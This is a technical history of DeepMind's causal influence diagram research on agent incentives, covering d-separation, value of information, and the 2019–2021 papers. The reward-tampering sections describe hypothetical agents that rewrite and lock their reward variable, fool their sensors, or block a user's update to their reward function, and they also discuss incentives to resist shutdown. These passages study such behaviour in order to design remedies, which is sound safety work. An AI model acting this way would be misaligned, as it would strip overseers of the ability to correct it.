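# Causal influence diagrams and the study of agent incentives at DeepMind, 2019 to 2026

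## Influence diagrams and causal models before 2019

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Nodes represent variables, arrows run from causes to effects, and two special kinds of node mark what an agent chooses and what counts as success for it. Decision analysts invented influence diagrams in the 1970s. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind began using a causal version to study the incentives of AI systems, and from late 2020 academics joined them in the Causal Incentives Working Group.

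The programme aimed to work out what a system trained on a given objective in a given environment would have reason to do, whatever its inner workings. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the Atari game Pong. A reinforcement learning agent, which is a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, plays against an opponent. It has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and therefore an incentive to learn where those places are. Nobody programmed in either aim. Both follow from the scoring rule and the layout of the game, so they can be identified before the agent is trained. The researchers hoped to do the same for systems whose side-aims matter more than they do in Pong.

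### Causal graphs, interventions and d-separation

The causal half of the method starts from directed acyclic graphs: nodes joined by arrows, with no way to follow the arrows from a node back to itself. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, relative to the variables the modeller chose to include. X is then a parent of Y, and whatever one can reach from X along the arrows is a descendant of X. The graph gives only the structure. To get a full model one adds, for each variable, the probability of its values given the values of its parents, and multiplies:

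P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ.

Such a model is causal because of how it treats interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together set the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To model someone overriding the mechanism and forcing the flame to low, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because the effects of an intervention only follow the direction of the arrows.

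Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA whose treatment of causality became the standard one, writes such an intervention as do(flame = low). The do-operator distinguishes forcing the flame low from observing that it is low. Only the observation is evidence that the knob is on low. In the formula above, do(X = x) removes the factor for X and fixes X at x in all the others. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) showed how to use a diagram to check whether one's assumptions suffice to estimate a causal effect without an experiment.

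D-separation tests whether one variable can carry information about another, given the variables already observed. The test uses three patterns of three nodes, and Ross Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an everyday example of each.

- Chain: yesterday's stock price → today's price → tomorrow's price. Yesterday's price is informative about tomorrow's, but only by way of today's. Someone who knows today's price learns nothing more from yesterday's.
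- Fork: first spin ← bias of the coin → second spin. Many coins favour one side when spun, so the first result is evidence about the next. For someone who already knows the bias it is useless.
- Collider: cold → sneezing ← cat allergy. Colds and cat allergies have nothing to do with each other. But when a visitor to a friend's house starts sneezing, they become rival explanations, and scratches on the furniture (a cat!) make the cold less likely.

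Observing the middle node blocks a chain or a fork and opens a collider. In general, a path between two variables is active given a set Z of observed variables if no middle node of a chain or fork on the path is in Z, and every collider on the path is in Z or has a descendant in Z. Two variables are d-separated given Z if no path between them is active, and d-connected otherwise.

Theorems from the late 1980s and the 1990s relate d-separation to probability. If two variables are d-separated, they are independent whatever the probabilities in the model. If they are d-connected, some choices of probabilities make them dependent, but not all do. In Shachter's example, a contestant wins a prize when two fair coins match. An arrow runs from each coin to the prize, but seeing one coin doesn't change the probability that the contestant has won. A graph can therefore rule out a dependence, but it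 can only show that one is possible. The incentive tests that DeepMind later based on d-separation have the same limit.

### Influence diagrams and the value of a forecast

In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and recall that the diagrams replaced awkward work with decision trees. A tree needs a branch for every combination of events, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables, while a diagram needs only one node per variable. Howard and Matheson first described the method with three colleagues in a 1976 report at SRI International in California, under a contract from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Their 1984 article, *Influence Diagrams* (reprinted in 2005), became the usual reference. It presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that people without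 technical training can follow.

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for what is uncertain, decision nodes for what the decision maker controls, and utility nodes for what the decision maker cares about. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the decision maker will know the variable at the arrow's tail when choosing. The link does not imply that the variable affects the choice, and Shachter warns readers against treating the arrows as a flow chart.

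The modeller supplies probabilities for every node except the decisions. A policy π fills that gap. For each thing the decision maker might observe, it states what to do, or with what probability to do each thing. Once a policy is in place, every variable has a distribution, and one can compute the expected utility

V(π) = E[sum of the utilities | π].

An optimal policy is one for which no other policy has a higher V.

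A lawn will serve as an example. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial by members of the working group, start from a causal graph in which rain and a sprinkler both affect how green the grass is. They then delete the probability table for the sprinkler and let an agent choose instead, which turns the graph into an influence diagram. Suppose rain has probability 0.4 and the owner's utilities are these:

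| | Rain (0.4) | No rain (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Water the lawn | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Do not water | 1 | 0 |

Without a forecast there is no information link, so the owner has to do the same thing whatever the weather. Watering yields 0.7 and not watering yields 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the best policy is to water.

Adding an information link from rain to the decision gives the owner a perfect forecast. The policy can then depend on the weather, and the best one is to water only when no rain is coming. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, which is 0.12 more than the owner can achieve without the forecast. This difference is the value of information. Shachter also calls it the value of clairvoyance, since it is the most utility the owner should give up for any news about the weather.

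An imperfect forecast is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose a forecast node is added between rain and the decision, and the forecast is right 80% of the time in either weather. When it predicts rain, the chance of rain is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, which is slightly better than the sure 0.7 from watering. Following the forecast then yields 0.712, a gain of 0.012. If the forecast is right only 75% of the time, the chance of rain after a wet forecast is about 0.67, so the owner should water regardless and the forecast has no value. The graph is the same in both cases. It shows that a forecast could be useful, but whether it is depends on the probabilities and payoffs.

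The owner cannot ask for a link from how green the grass is next week to today's decision. The decision affects the grass, so the link would create a cycle.

### When the arrows mean causes

These calculations do not require the arrow from rain to forecast to be causal. Decision analysts used arrows between chance nodes to record probabilistic dependence. Reversing this arrow and recomputing the tables with Bayes' rule gives the same 0.712, although a causal reading of the reversed arrow would imply that changing the forecast could change the chance of rain. Shachter makes the same reversal in a similar problem, about choosing a holiday activity, to convert the diagram into a decision tree.

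In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, points out that the chain A → B → C, the same chain reversed, and the fork A ← B → C all encode only that A and C are independent given B. Only the collider, A → B ← C, differs. Data on which variables are associated therefore cannot distinguish the chain from the fork without further assumptions. Dawid compares the arrows to construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house.

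Dawid's remedy, which goes back to a 2002 article on influence diagrams, is to represent interventions as nodes in the graph. An intervention on A becomes a node F with an arrow into A. F takes the value "idle" when A comes about naturally, and otherwise takes the value forced on A. It has no probability distribution, because it is set from outside. The ordinary d-separation rule then gives causal answers. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C are equivalent, but adding F distinguishes them. In F → A → B → C, an active path runs from F to C, so forcing A can change C. In F → A ← B ← C, A is a collider that blocks the path, so forcing A changes neither B nor C. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) concedes that some twenty years of arguing for this approach had had disappointingly little effect. The approach did eventually reach the DeepMind group, whose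 later mechanised causal graphs use the same device, with an extra node for the rule that governs each variable.

In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), David Heckerman of Microsoft Research and Shachter pointed out that an ordinary influence diagram can omit a decision's effect on its result. Their example was a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever side one bets on, so winning is independent of the bet and the diagram needs no arrow between them. Yet on any particular toss, the bet determines whether one wins. Heckerman and Shachter used the name "causal influence diagram" for a diagram that meets a stricter condition: no change of decision can alter a node while the node's parents keep their values. The coin diagram fails this condition if it has no arrow from the bet to winning.

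A year later, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter questioned Pearl's notion of an intervention that sets one variable and affects others only through it. Suppose a researcher tests whether wealth makes a person happy by giving them money they know is stolen. Most people would mind that it was stolen, so the gift affects happiness directly as well as through wealth, and does not meet Pearl's definition. But recognizing this requires already knowing what causes what. Heckerman and Shachter preferred to start from decisions and define causes relative to them. For instance, whether gender is a cause of breast cancer may have one answer relative to a change of chromosomes at conception and another relative to surgery at birth.

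For questions about what would have happened under a different choice, they required a "canonical form", in which every variable that a decision affects is a deterministic function of its parents and all the uncertainty is in nodes that the decision cannot affect. According to Everitt and colleagues, Dawid objected in 2002 that this forces modellers to invent functions they know nothing about, and that the invented functions can change the answer.

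*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates the objection with the example of taking aspirin for a headache. The logarithm of the headache's duration is Y₁ = μ₁ + E₁ with aspirin and Y₀ = μ₀ + E₀ without it, where the errors have mean zero, variance σ² and correlation ρ. The benefit to a particular person depends on Y₁ − Y₀, which has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, aspirin changes the log duration of every headache by the same amount. If ρ = 0, it may help one person and harm another. No data can determine ρ, because nobody can have the same headache both with and without aspirin. But ρ is irrelevant to deciding whether to take aspirin, because that decision requires only the separate distributions of Y₁ and Y₀. It matters only for "what if" questions about a particular case. Two of the four incentive definitions that the DeepMind group later adopted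 involve questions of that kind, so Dawid's objection applies to them.

Everitt and colleagues followed Pearl and made every arrow in their diagrams causal. Heckerman and Shachter had required less, since their condition applies only to variables downstream of a decision. Making every arrow causal lets one ask what an agent would gain by controlling any node, without first adding a decision that controls it. But it also requires that an intervention make sense for every node, and the stolen money example suggests that this should not be taken for granted.

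### From advising people to predicting systems

Two commentaries on a 1984 article disagree about how important influence diagrams had been to AI research. Pearl (2005), in *Influence diagrams – historical and personal perspectives*, judged that their early influence on automated reasoning was mild because they lacked formal foundations. *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* called their impact substantial. Researchers mostly used the diagrams to compute good decisions.

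In decision analysis, an influence diagram represents the decision problem of the person seeking advice. In Shachter's example of a screening test for a disease, treatment is a decision node in the patient's diagram but a chance node in the diagram of the health care provider who offers the test, because someone else makes that choice. Everitt and colleagues used the decision node for the choice made by the system under study and the utility node for its training objective, and they left the analyst out of the diagram. The calculations are the same, but a decision analyst computes the optimal policy in order to recommend it, while a safety researcher assumes that training will find something close to it and asks what that policy would involve.

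For the lawn's owner, the figure of 0.12 is a guide to how much to pay for a forecast. If a trained controller runs the sprinkler instead, the figure is a reason to expect that the controller will come to rely on weather data if it has them, and otherwise on any other input that correlates with rain. Earlier researchers had already used d-separation to find information links that a decision maker can ignore, mainly to speed up the search for a good policy. Everitt and colleagues wanted to use the same tests to learn about the system itself, including what it would gain from observing variables that are hidden from it.

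Everitt and colleagues connect the change to a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, while the intentional stance assumes that it has a goal and acts sensibly to achieve it. A causal graph suits the physical stance and an influence diagram the intentional one. They grant that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. That defence seems fair but incomplete, because a very capable system might still have learned to pursue something other than its training objective, a possibility the programme took up only later.

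By the late 2010s, AI safety researchers had several worries about agents' incentives. An agent that can earn no more reward once it is switched off has a reason to prevent that, whatever its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions might earn more by influencing the people who read them. If a respected system forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, for example, investors may panic and make the forecast come true. An agent might also interfere with the reward itself. In 2014 a player showed that the right sequence of moves makes Super Mario World run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score.

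Researchers tended to treat each of these worries separately, with a philosophical argument or a mathematical model made for that one problem. Tom Everitt wrote several such papers as a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. One from 2016 concerned rational agents that can modify their own policy or utility function, and another from that year dealt with wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its reward signal. A 2017 paper on corrupted reward signals already had DeepMind co-authors, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The speaker biography for Everitt's London seminar (Everitt, 2022) describes his thesis, finished in 2018, as the first devoted entirely to the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

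In the thesis and a 2018 report with Hutter, Everitt used causal graphs to try to bring several of the reward problems into one framework. A plain causal graph has no decision or utility nodes, so it does not show what an agent stands to gain. Everitt and Hutter had to use separate theorems for that.

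## The first DeepMind papers, 2019: incentives, safety proposals and reward tampering

Researchers at DeepMind released three papers on causal influence diagrams (CIDs) in 2019. In February they defined two incentives and gave tests for finding them in a diagram. In June they represented the main proposals for safe AI as CIDs, and in August they studied agents that interfere with their own reward.

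### Observation and intervention incentives

The February paper deals with diagrams that contain a single decision. Everitt and colleagues defined an agent as having an observation incentive for a variable X if X has a positive value of information. For an intervention incentive, they asked what the agent could achieve if it also chose how X comes about. The incentive exists if

max V(π, c) > max V(π)

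On the left, the agent chooses both a policy π and a new probability table c for X, while on the right it chooses only the policy. Decision analysts call the difference between the two sides the value of control.

The paper's running example is a machine learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake. Its utility is the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot observe, so it relies on a fitness tracker. The diagram has these arrows:

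- physical activity → fitness ← calorie intake
- physical activity → step count ← tracker firmware
- step count → estimated walking distance

The system sees the step count and the estimated distance, so each has an information link to the decision about calories.

The graphical criterion for observation incentives uses d-separation. A node X passes if it is d-connected to some utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Physical activity passes because it has an arrow into fitness. The step count passes because activity, which the agent does not observe, is a common cause of steps and fitness. The estimated distance fails because it is the step count times 0.8 metres, so a system that already has the step count learns nothing from it.

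To find intervention incentives, one first deletes the information links from observations that failed this test, which leaves the minimal reduction. X has an intervention incentive if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. Activity has such a path. So does the firmware, but its path runs through the step count and then the decision, so better firmware helps only by giving the system better information. The definition lets the agent choose a whole probability table for X because of cases like this: fixing the step count at 10,000 would be useless, while making it track activity more closely would help. The estimated distance has no path to a utility node left, so improving it would not help.

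A variable can be worth observing but not worth influencing, or the reverse. Dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them some other way would not improve anyone's fitness. The tracker's designer is worth influencing, because a more skilled designer would have produced a better tracker, but facts about the designer add nothing if the system already knows the firmware.

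Everitt and colleagues proved that both criteria are sound, meaning that they never miss an incentive that could exist, and complete, meaning that every incentive they flag exists in some model with that graph. Earlier researchers had mostly proved only soundness for the observation criterion, and nobody had published a graphical criterion for intervention incentives. Completeness is a modest guarantee because it requires only one set of probabilities that produces the flagged incentive. The researchers thought an existing theorem on d-separation would probably extend to show that almost all sets of probabilities do, but they did not prove this.

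The paper's subtitle was "Part I: Single Action Settings". Everitt, Ortega and Legg planned a Part II on settings with multiple decisions and multiple agents, and revised versions of Part I still listed it as forthcoming. Research on diagrams with multiple agents came out in 2021 under a different title.

### Control that the agent could never exercise

In the lawn example, the owner can get at most 0.7 without a forecast. If the owner also controlled the weather, they would make it rain, leave the sprinkler off and get 1. The owner therefore has an intervention incentive on rain under the February definition, even though the sprinkler cannot cause rain.

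*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argued that the 2019 definitions overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy, because they include incentives that don't affect what the agent does. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can do nothing to bring that about. A pilot has an observation incentive for the altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The correction came from within the programme, as Everitt and Legg were among the co-authors. The 2020 replacement for the intervention incentive also requires that the agent be able to influence the variable X, with a directed path from the decision to X and on to utility.

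Everitt and colleagues had considered this point in the original paper. They chose the word "intervention" because it suggests a change from outside the model, and they remarked that an agent cannot change gravity, however much it would gain by doing so. They kept the wide definition because a diagram only approximates reality. For example, a diagram of poker may contain no link from the opponent's cards to the player's decision, but a real player can sneak a look. That seems a good reason to use the wide definition when deciding what to protect, one of the paper's stated purposes, but the definition is a poor basis for predicting behaviour.

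### Drawing the safety proposals

By 2019 researchers had made several proposals for building advanced AI safely, each with its own vocabulary and assumptions. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, put them into one notation. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning in a Markov decision process: at each step the agent observes a state and acts, the state and action determine the next state, and each state yields a reward. They then showed what various proposals add to this diagram or replace it with. The main ones were:

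- Reward modelling: the agent learns a reward function from human feedback while it acts.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL): a human and an agent work towards the same reward, but only the human knows what it is.
- Counterfactual oracles: a question-answering system aims to be right in a hypothetical world where nobody reads its answers.
- Debate: two systems argue for rival answers, and a human judge rewards the more convincing one.
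- Iterated distillation and amplification: a person answers a hard question by combining a system's answers to easier ones, and the result serves to train a stronger system.
- Comprehensive AI services: many specialized systems do the work that one general agent might otherwise do.

Reward modelling and CIRL sound alike, since in both the agent learns what a person wants. Their diagrams differ in where the person's preferences enter:

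- Reward modelling: preferences → feedback → reward
- CIRL: preferences → reward, and preferences → human's action → next state

In reward modelling, the feedback determines the reward. The feedback also depends on what the agent has done so far, so a path leads from the agent's actions through the feedback to its later rewards. An agent could therefore earn more reward by influencing the people who give the feedback. In CIRL, the reward comes directly from the human's true preferences, and the human's actions are only evidence about those preferences, apart from their ordinary effects on the world. This removes the path through feedback, but the agent never sees its reward and may not know how well it did even when the task is over.

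The counterfactual oracle is meant to keep a trusted forecaster from making its own forecasts come true. In an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the world and the world determines whether the answer earns a reward, so the system has both the means and a motive to influence events. The February paper had already described this remedy, from Stuart Armstrong, in which the operators toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0, which cuts the arrows into the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from answer to world, and the system later earns 1 or −1 depending on whether it was right. The system therefore never has both the means and a motive at the same time. The drawback is that it learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which is not always what the reader wants to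 know.

Some proposals fit the notation badly. The diagram for comprehensive AI services can show many small agents, but not the collection as a whole, which has no single objective. The diagrams for reward modelling and iterated distillation leave out the recursive step, in which earlier systems help to train later ones, although that step is meant to make the proposals work for very capable systems. The modeller also has to decide how much detail to include. As Everitt and colleagues note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, the reward function can be a separate node or part of the state. If it is part of the state, an agent rewriting its reward function looks the same in the diagram as an agent taking any other action that changes the state. So a diagram will help someone reason about a risk they already suspect, but it is less likely to reveal one they had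 not thought of.

Attempts to diagram further proposals ran into a different problem. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with a safety layer, meant to stop it from interfering when people revise its utility function. The best available diagram of this agent fitted an unsafe version without the layer equally well, because the two agents differed in how they computed their objective, and a graph does not show the computation inside a node. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) tried to diagram "indifference methods", which adjust an agent's objective so that it neither seeks nor resists some event, such as its own shutdown. These methods proved much harder to draw than expected. The paper eventually used one or two diagrams per agent, which made it easy to see how to combine three safety mechanisms in one system.

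### Three targets for tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) examines how an agent can collect reward without doing its task. The agent can exploit a mistake in the reward function as written, which Everitt and Hutter call reward gaming, or alter the process that produces the reward, which is reward tampering. An agent that tampers changes its objective to match reality, instead of changing reality to match its objective as a well-behaved agent would. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published a revised version under the same title in 2021, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors.

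The 2019 paper sorts tampering by its target:

- The reward function. A program that administers a computer network notices a variable in memory that matches its own reward exactly. It raises the variable, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again.
- The feedback that trains the reward function. A city government run by AI learns from preferences that citizens submit online, and discovers that it can submit preferences itself.
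- The input to the reward function. A robot tapes pictures in front of its camera, so that the reward function registers a finished task.

These examples are hypothetical, as are most of the others in the paper. The real ones include rats that could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, and kept pressing it until they forgot to eat. They also include an agent that was supposed to grab an object but learned instead to place its hand so that human judges thought it was holding the object.

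Everitt and Hutter used a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the version with a modifiable reward function, two tiles hold the weights, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and standing on a tile flips the sign of its weight. The most rewarding strategy is to flip the weight for rocks and then push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

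A node in the diagram carries a tampering incentive if the agent's action can affect it and a path leads from it to a reward without passing through another of the agent's own actions. If every path did pass through the agent's actions, the node would be useful only as a source of information. Everitt and Hutter's requirement that the agent's action can affect the node already avoided the problem that Carey and colleagues identified in the February definition. The working group later made the idea precise as the instrumental control incentive.

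Everitt and Hutter expected a capable enough agent to get around most defences of its reward function, such as isolation or encryption, so they looked for changes to the objective that would leave the agent with no reason to try. None of the main remedies they considered was new. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed one in 2007 and Bill Hibbard another in 2012, and CIRL dates from 2016. The paper added a common account, in which each kind of tampering corresponds to a path in a diagram and each remedy removes that path. It supports this account with arguments from the diagrams and a small worked calculation, not experiments with trained agents.

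### Rewriting the reward function

Write Sₜ for the state at time t, leaving out the reward function, and Θₜ for the reward function in force at that time. The reward Rₜ depends on both. The agent's first action A₁ can then reach the next reward in two ways:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by doing the task
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing how the reward function scores the result

In Schmidhuber's remedy, which Everitt and Hutter call current-reward-function optimization, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them all with the current reward function, Θ₁. This replaces the arrows Θ₂ → R₂ and Θ₃ → R₃ with arrows from Θ₁ to R₂ and R₃. Since Θ₁ was fixed before the agent acted, the agent cannot influence it.

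Suppose an agent has two steps. The original reward function gives a reward of 5 for each step spent on the task. The agent can instead spend the first step rewriting the function, which earns no reward on that step. The new function gives 100 for an idle step and 0 for a step spent on the task.

| Plan | Reward received | Score by the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Work, then work | 10 | 10 |
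| Rewrite, then idle | 100 | 0 |
| Rewrite, then work | 0 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will tamper, since 100 is more than 10, while an agent that scores plans by the original function will work in both steps. The second agent may know that tampering would bring in 100, but that reward comes from the tampered function, which it does not use to choose its plan.

For this to work, the agent needs what Everitt and Hutter call query access, meaning that it can evaluate the reward function at any state without going there. This is often feasible, because the reward function is usually a computer program. Planning with a model of the world is not enough, because many agents that do so also learn to predict their rewards from the rewards they have received. An agent that steps on a weight tile by accident may learn that doing so increases its reward, and then plan to do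 it again.

The argument also requires that the reward function not directly affect the rest of the world. This fails, for example, if others can read the agent's reward function and will make a deal only with agents that have the right one. Changing the function could then be worthwhile even when judged by the original function.

### Agents that foresee a change of objective

If something changes the reward function halfway through a task, an agent that uses current-reward-function optimization starts to pursue a different goal and may undo its own work. In the grid, an agent might carry rocks into the goal area until the weights change, and then carry them out again. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency. They compare agents that take it into account when planning with agents that ignore it.

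A variation on the two-step example shows the difference. The agent receives a reward of 5 for each step it spends on its task. After the first step, its user will install a new reward function that rewards only some other task. The agent could block the update, but diverting effort to do so would reduce its first reward from 5 to 4.

- An agent that foresees the change knows that after the update it will abandon the original task. Judged by the current function, allowing the update yields 5 + 0 = 5 and blocking it yields 4 + 5 = 9. It blocks the update.
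- An agent that ignores the change plans as if it would go on serving the current function. It values allowing the update at 5 + 5 = 10 and blocking it at 9. It lets the user proceed.

If a hardware fault were about to scramble the reward function, instead of the user changing it, both agents would make the same calculations as before, and neither would distinguish the accident from a correction. The agent with foresight would prevent the damage, as its owner would want, while the other would let it happen.

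In the diagram, Everitt and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate agent with its own rewards. Foresight corresponds to the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the first action affects the next reward function, which determines the next action, which affects a state that the first agent cares about. This path represents Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems would tend to protect their goals. An agent without foresight plans as if A₂ would also serve Θ₁. Knowing Θ₂ would then make no difference to A₂, so one can delete the information link between them, which removes the path. The resulting diagram describes only the agent's planning assumption, so this kind of agent needs a second diagram for the real situation.

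Earlier writers had called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it. Everitt and Hutter considered an agent without foresight only weakly corrigible, because it has no reason to prevent an update but also no reason to keep updates possible. In their example, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds and will then try to change the reward function, but it starts the process anyway because the current function rewards diamonds. In the grid, the same kind of agent will walk over the weight tiles if they lie on the shortest route, even though this reverses its goals. A designer could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles, but Everitt and Hutter thought experiments were needed to find out whether such penalties can be specified reliably in a complicated environment.

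### Influencing the feedback

The remedy so far assumes that the reward function was correct from the start. Reward modelling avoids this assumption by learning the function from feedback, but it lets the agent's actions affect the reward through that feedback. Everitt and Hutter add two characters to the grid, an expert who truthfully reports what the user wants and a fool who gives the same answer whatever the user wants.

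In a simplified version calculated by hand, the user wants diamonds and the expert has already said so. The agent has two actions left. Each attempt to collect a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, so two attempts have an expected reward of 0.5. The agent can instead ask the fool, who always answers "rock", and then pick up a rock, which never fails. If the learned reward function treats the latest answer as correct, this plan earns a reward of 1. An agent that judges plans by its current estimate of what the user wants values the same plan at 0.

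Foresight is harmful if the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their opinions. An agent that foresees changes to its reward function runs from both, because either might change its present objective. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other. An agent without foresight doesn't run from anyone, so it usually learns the right goal, provided that it is more likely to encounter good feedback than bad.

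Uninfluenceable reward learning goes further. As in CIRL, the reward depends directly on the user's true preferences Θ*, which the agent never observes. This cuts the arrows from feedback to reward. The agent treats feedback as evidence about Θ* and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. Whatever policy π it follows, its expected estimate after seeing the evidence equals its present one:

E[P(Θ* = θ | evidence) | π] = P(Θ* = θ)

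If the agent gives diamonds and rocks a 50% chance each, asking the expert will make it certain of diamonds half the time and of rocks the other half, so the average is still 50%. Asking the fool changes nothing, because the agent knows in advance what the fool will say. No policy can, on average, push the estimate towards whichever goal is easier to achieve. Feedback still affects later rewards through the agent's later actions, so the agent gains by making it more informative. Unlike current-reward-function optimization, this gives the agent a reason to keep the user able to give feedback and to avoid steps it could not reverse if it turned out to be wrong about the user's wishes.

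These advantages depend on the designer correctly specifying how feedback relates to Θ*, which may be hard. The agent never observes Θ*, so it cannot learn this relationship from experience. The specification has to cover every situation, including those in which the agent has corrupted the feedback. If it gives the fool and the expert equal credibility, the agent may consult both and average their answers, and it can become very confident of something false. Everitt and Hutter suggest reusing part of the earlier remedy by having the agent plan as if the specification would never change, so that it would not resist a correction.

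They also describe a method close to the counterfactual oracle. It scores the states that actually occur by the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a policy known to be safe. The agent uses real feedback only as evidence about this hypothetical feedback. The designer needs a safe policy, and the agent needs a good enough model of the world to work out what would have happened under it, but the method may be less sensitive to some mistakes in the assumed relation between preferences and feedback.

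### Fooling the sensors

Even a correct reward function can give the wrong result if it receives false information. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only the nine tiles around the agent. The agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to this view, like a picture taped to a camera. Once fake diamonds cover the whole view, the agent collects the largest possible reward as soon as it reaches the goal area. It must memorize the route first, because the fake diamonds block its view. The need to see discourages tampering to some extent when the agent and the reward function share a camera, but nothing discourages it when the reward function has its own.

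The path in this case leads from the action to the state of the sensor, to the observation, and then to the reward. Hibbard's remedy, a model-based utility function, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the observation, which removes the arrow from observation to reward. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera knows that it has done so, so its estimate of the number of real diamonds does not go up. Observations still help the agent act well, so it has a reason to keep them accurate.

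To put this into practice, the designer has to find the agent's beliefs about diamonds in a learned representation that people may not be able to read and that can shift as the agent learns. The representation may not separate real diamonds from fake ones cleanly, and a reward attached to the wrong concept would bring the incentive back. The reward calculation must also use the agent's current beliefs about future states, because if it used the beliefs the agent will hold later, the agent could gain by arranging to be deceived.

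## Four incentives and the graphical tests for them, 2020 to 2022

The incentive definitions of 2019 covered variables that an agent could neither see nor influence, which made them a poor guide to behaviour. Carey and colleagues proposed replacements in 2020. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combined the old and new concepts in one theory of four incentives. Value of information and value of control measure what an agent would gain if it could observe or set a variable. The response incentive and the instrumental control incentive concern what an agent does with the observations and influence it already has. The paper gives a test for each incentive based on the arrows of a diagram with one decision, and proves that each test is sound and complete.

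### Structural causal influence models

The values of information and control compare averages, so probability tables are enough to calculate them. The other two incentives ask what would have happened in a particular case if one variable had been different. For this, Everitt and colleagues used a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), which Dawid had anticipated in 2002 under another name. It has four parts:

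- a causal influence diagram;
- an exogenous variable for each node, which stands for everything relevant to that node that the diagram leaves out;
- a function for each node except the decision, which gives the node's value from its parents and its exogenous variable;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which must be independent of one another.

All the randomness is in the exogenous variables. A full list of their values, written ε, describes one case, such as one user on one day. The policy supplies the missing function for the decision D, and can use D's own exogenous variable to randomize. Once the policy is in place, ε determines every variable in the model. D(ε) is the decision in that case, and D_x(ε) is what the decision would have been in the same case if an intervention had set X to x.

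Suppose a system chooses which posts to show a user, and political posts agitate users with probability 0.8 and neutral posts with probability 0.1. A SCIM needs a function that produces these probabilities, and one way to get it is to divide users into three groups: 70% become agitated only if they see political posts, 10% become agitated whatever they see, and 20% always stay calm. The exogenous variable for the user's opinion records which group the user is in. But a different division fits equally well: 80% become agitated only if they see political posts, 10% only if they see neutral posts, and 10% never. No data on who saw what can settle which division is right, a difficulty Dawid had raised about headaches and aspirin.

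### Which observations an agent can ignore

The paper's main example for information is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's utility is its accuracy, and it sees each applicant's gender and high school. The diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

In this hypothetical population, race affects grades only through the school a student attended, and gender doesn't affect them at all.

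An observation is material if deleting its information link lowers the best expected utility the agent can achieve. Checking this requires the model's probabilities and utilities, but materiality has a graphical counterpart: an observation is requisite if it passes the 2019 d-separation test for an observation incentive. High school is requisite because of the path through education and grade, while gender is not, because its only arrow goes into the decision. Deleting the link from gender to the decision gives the minimal reduction.

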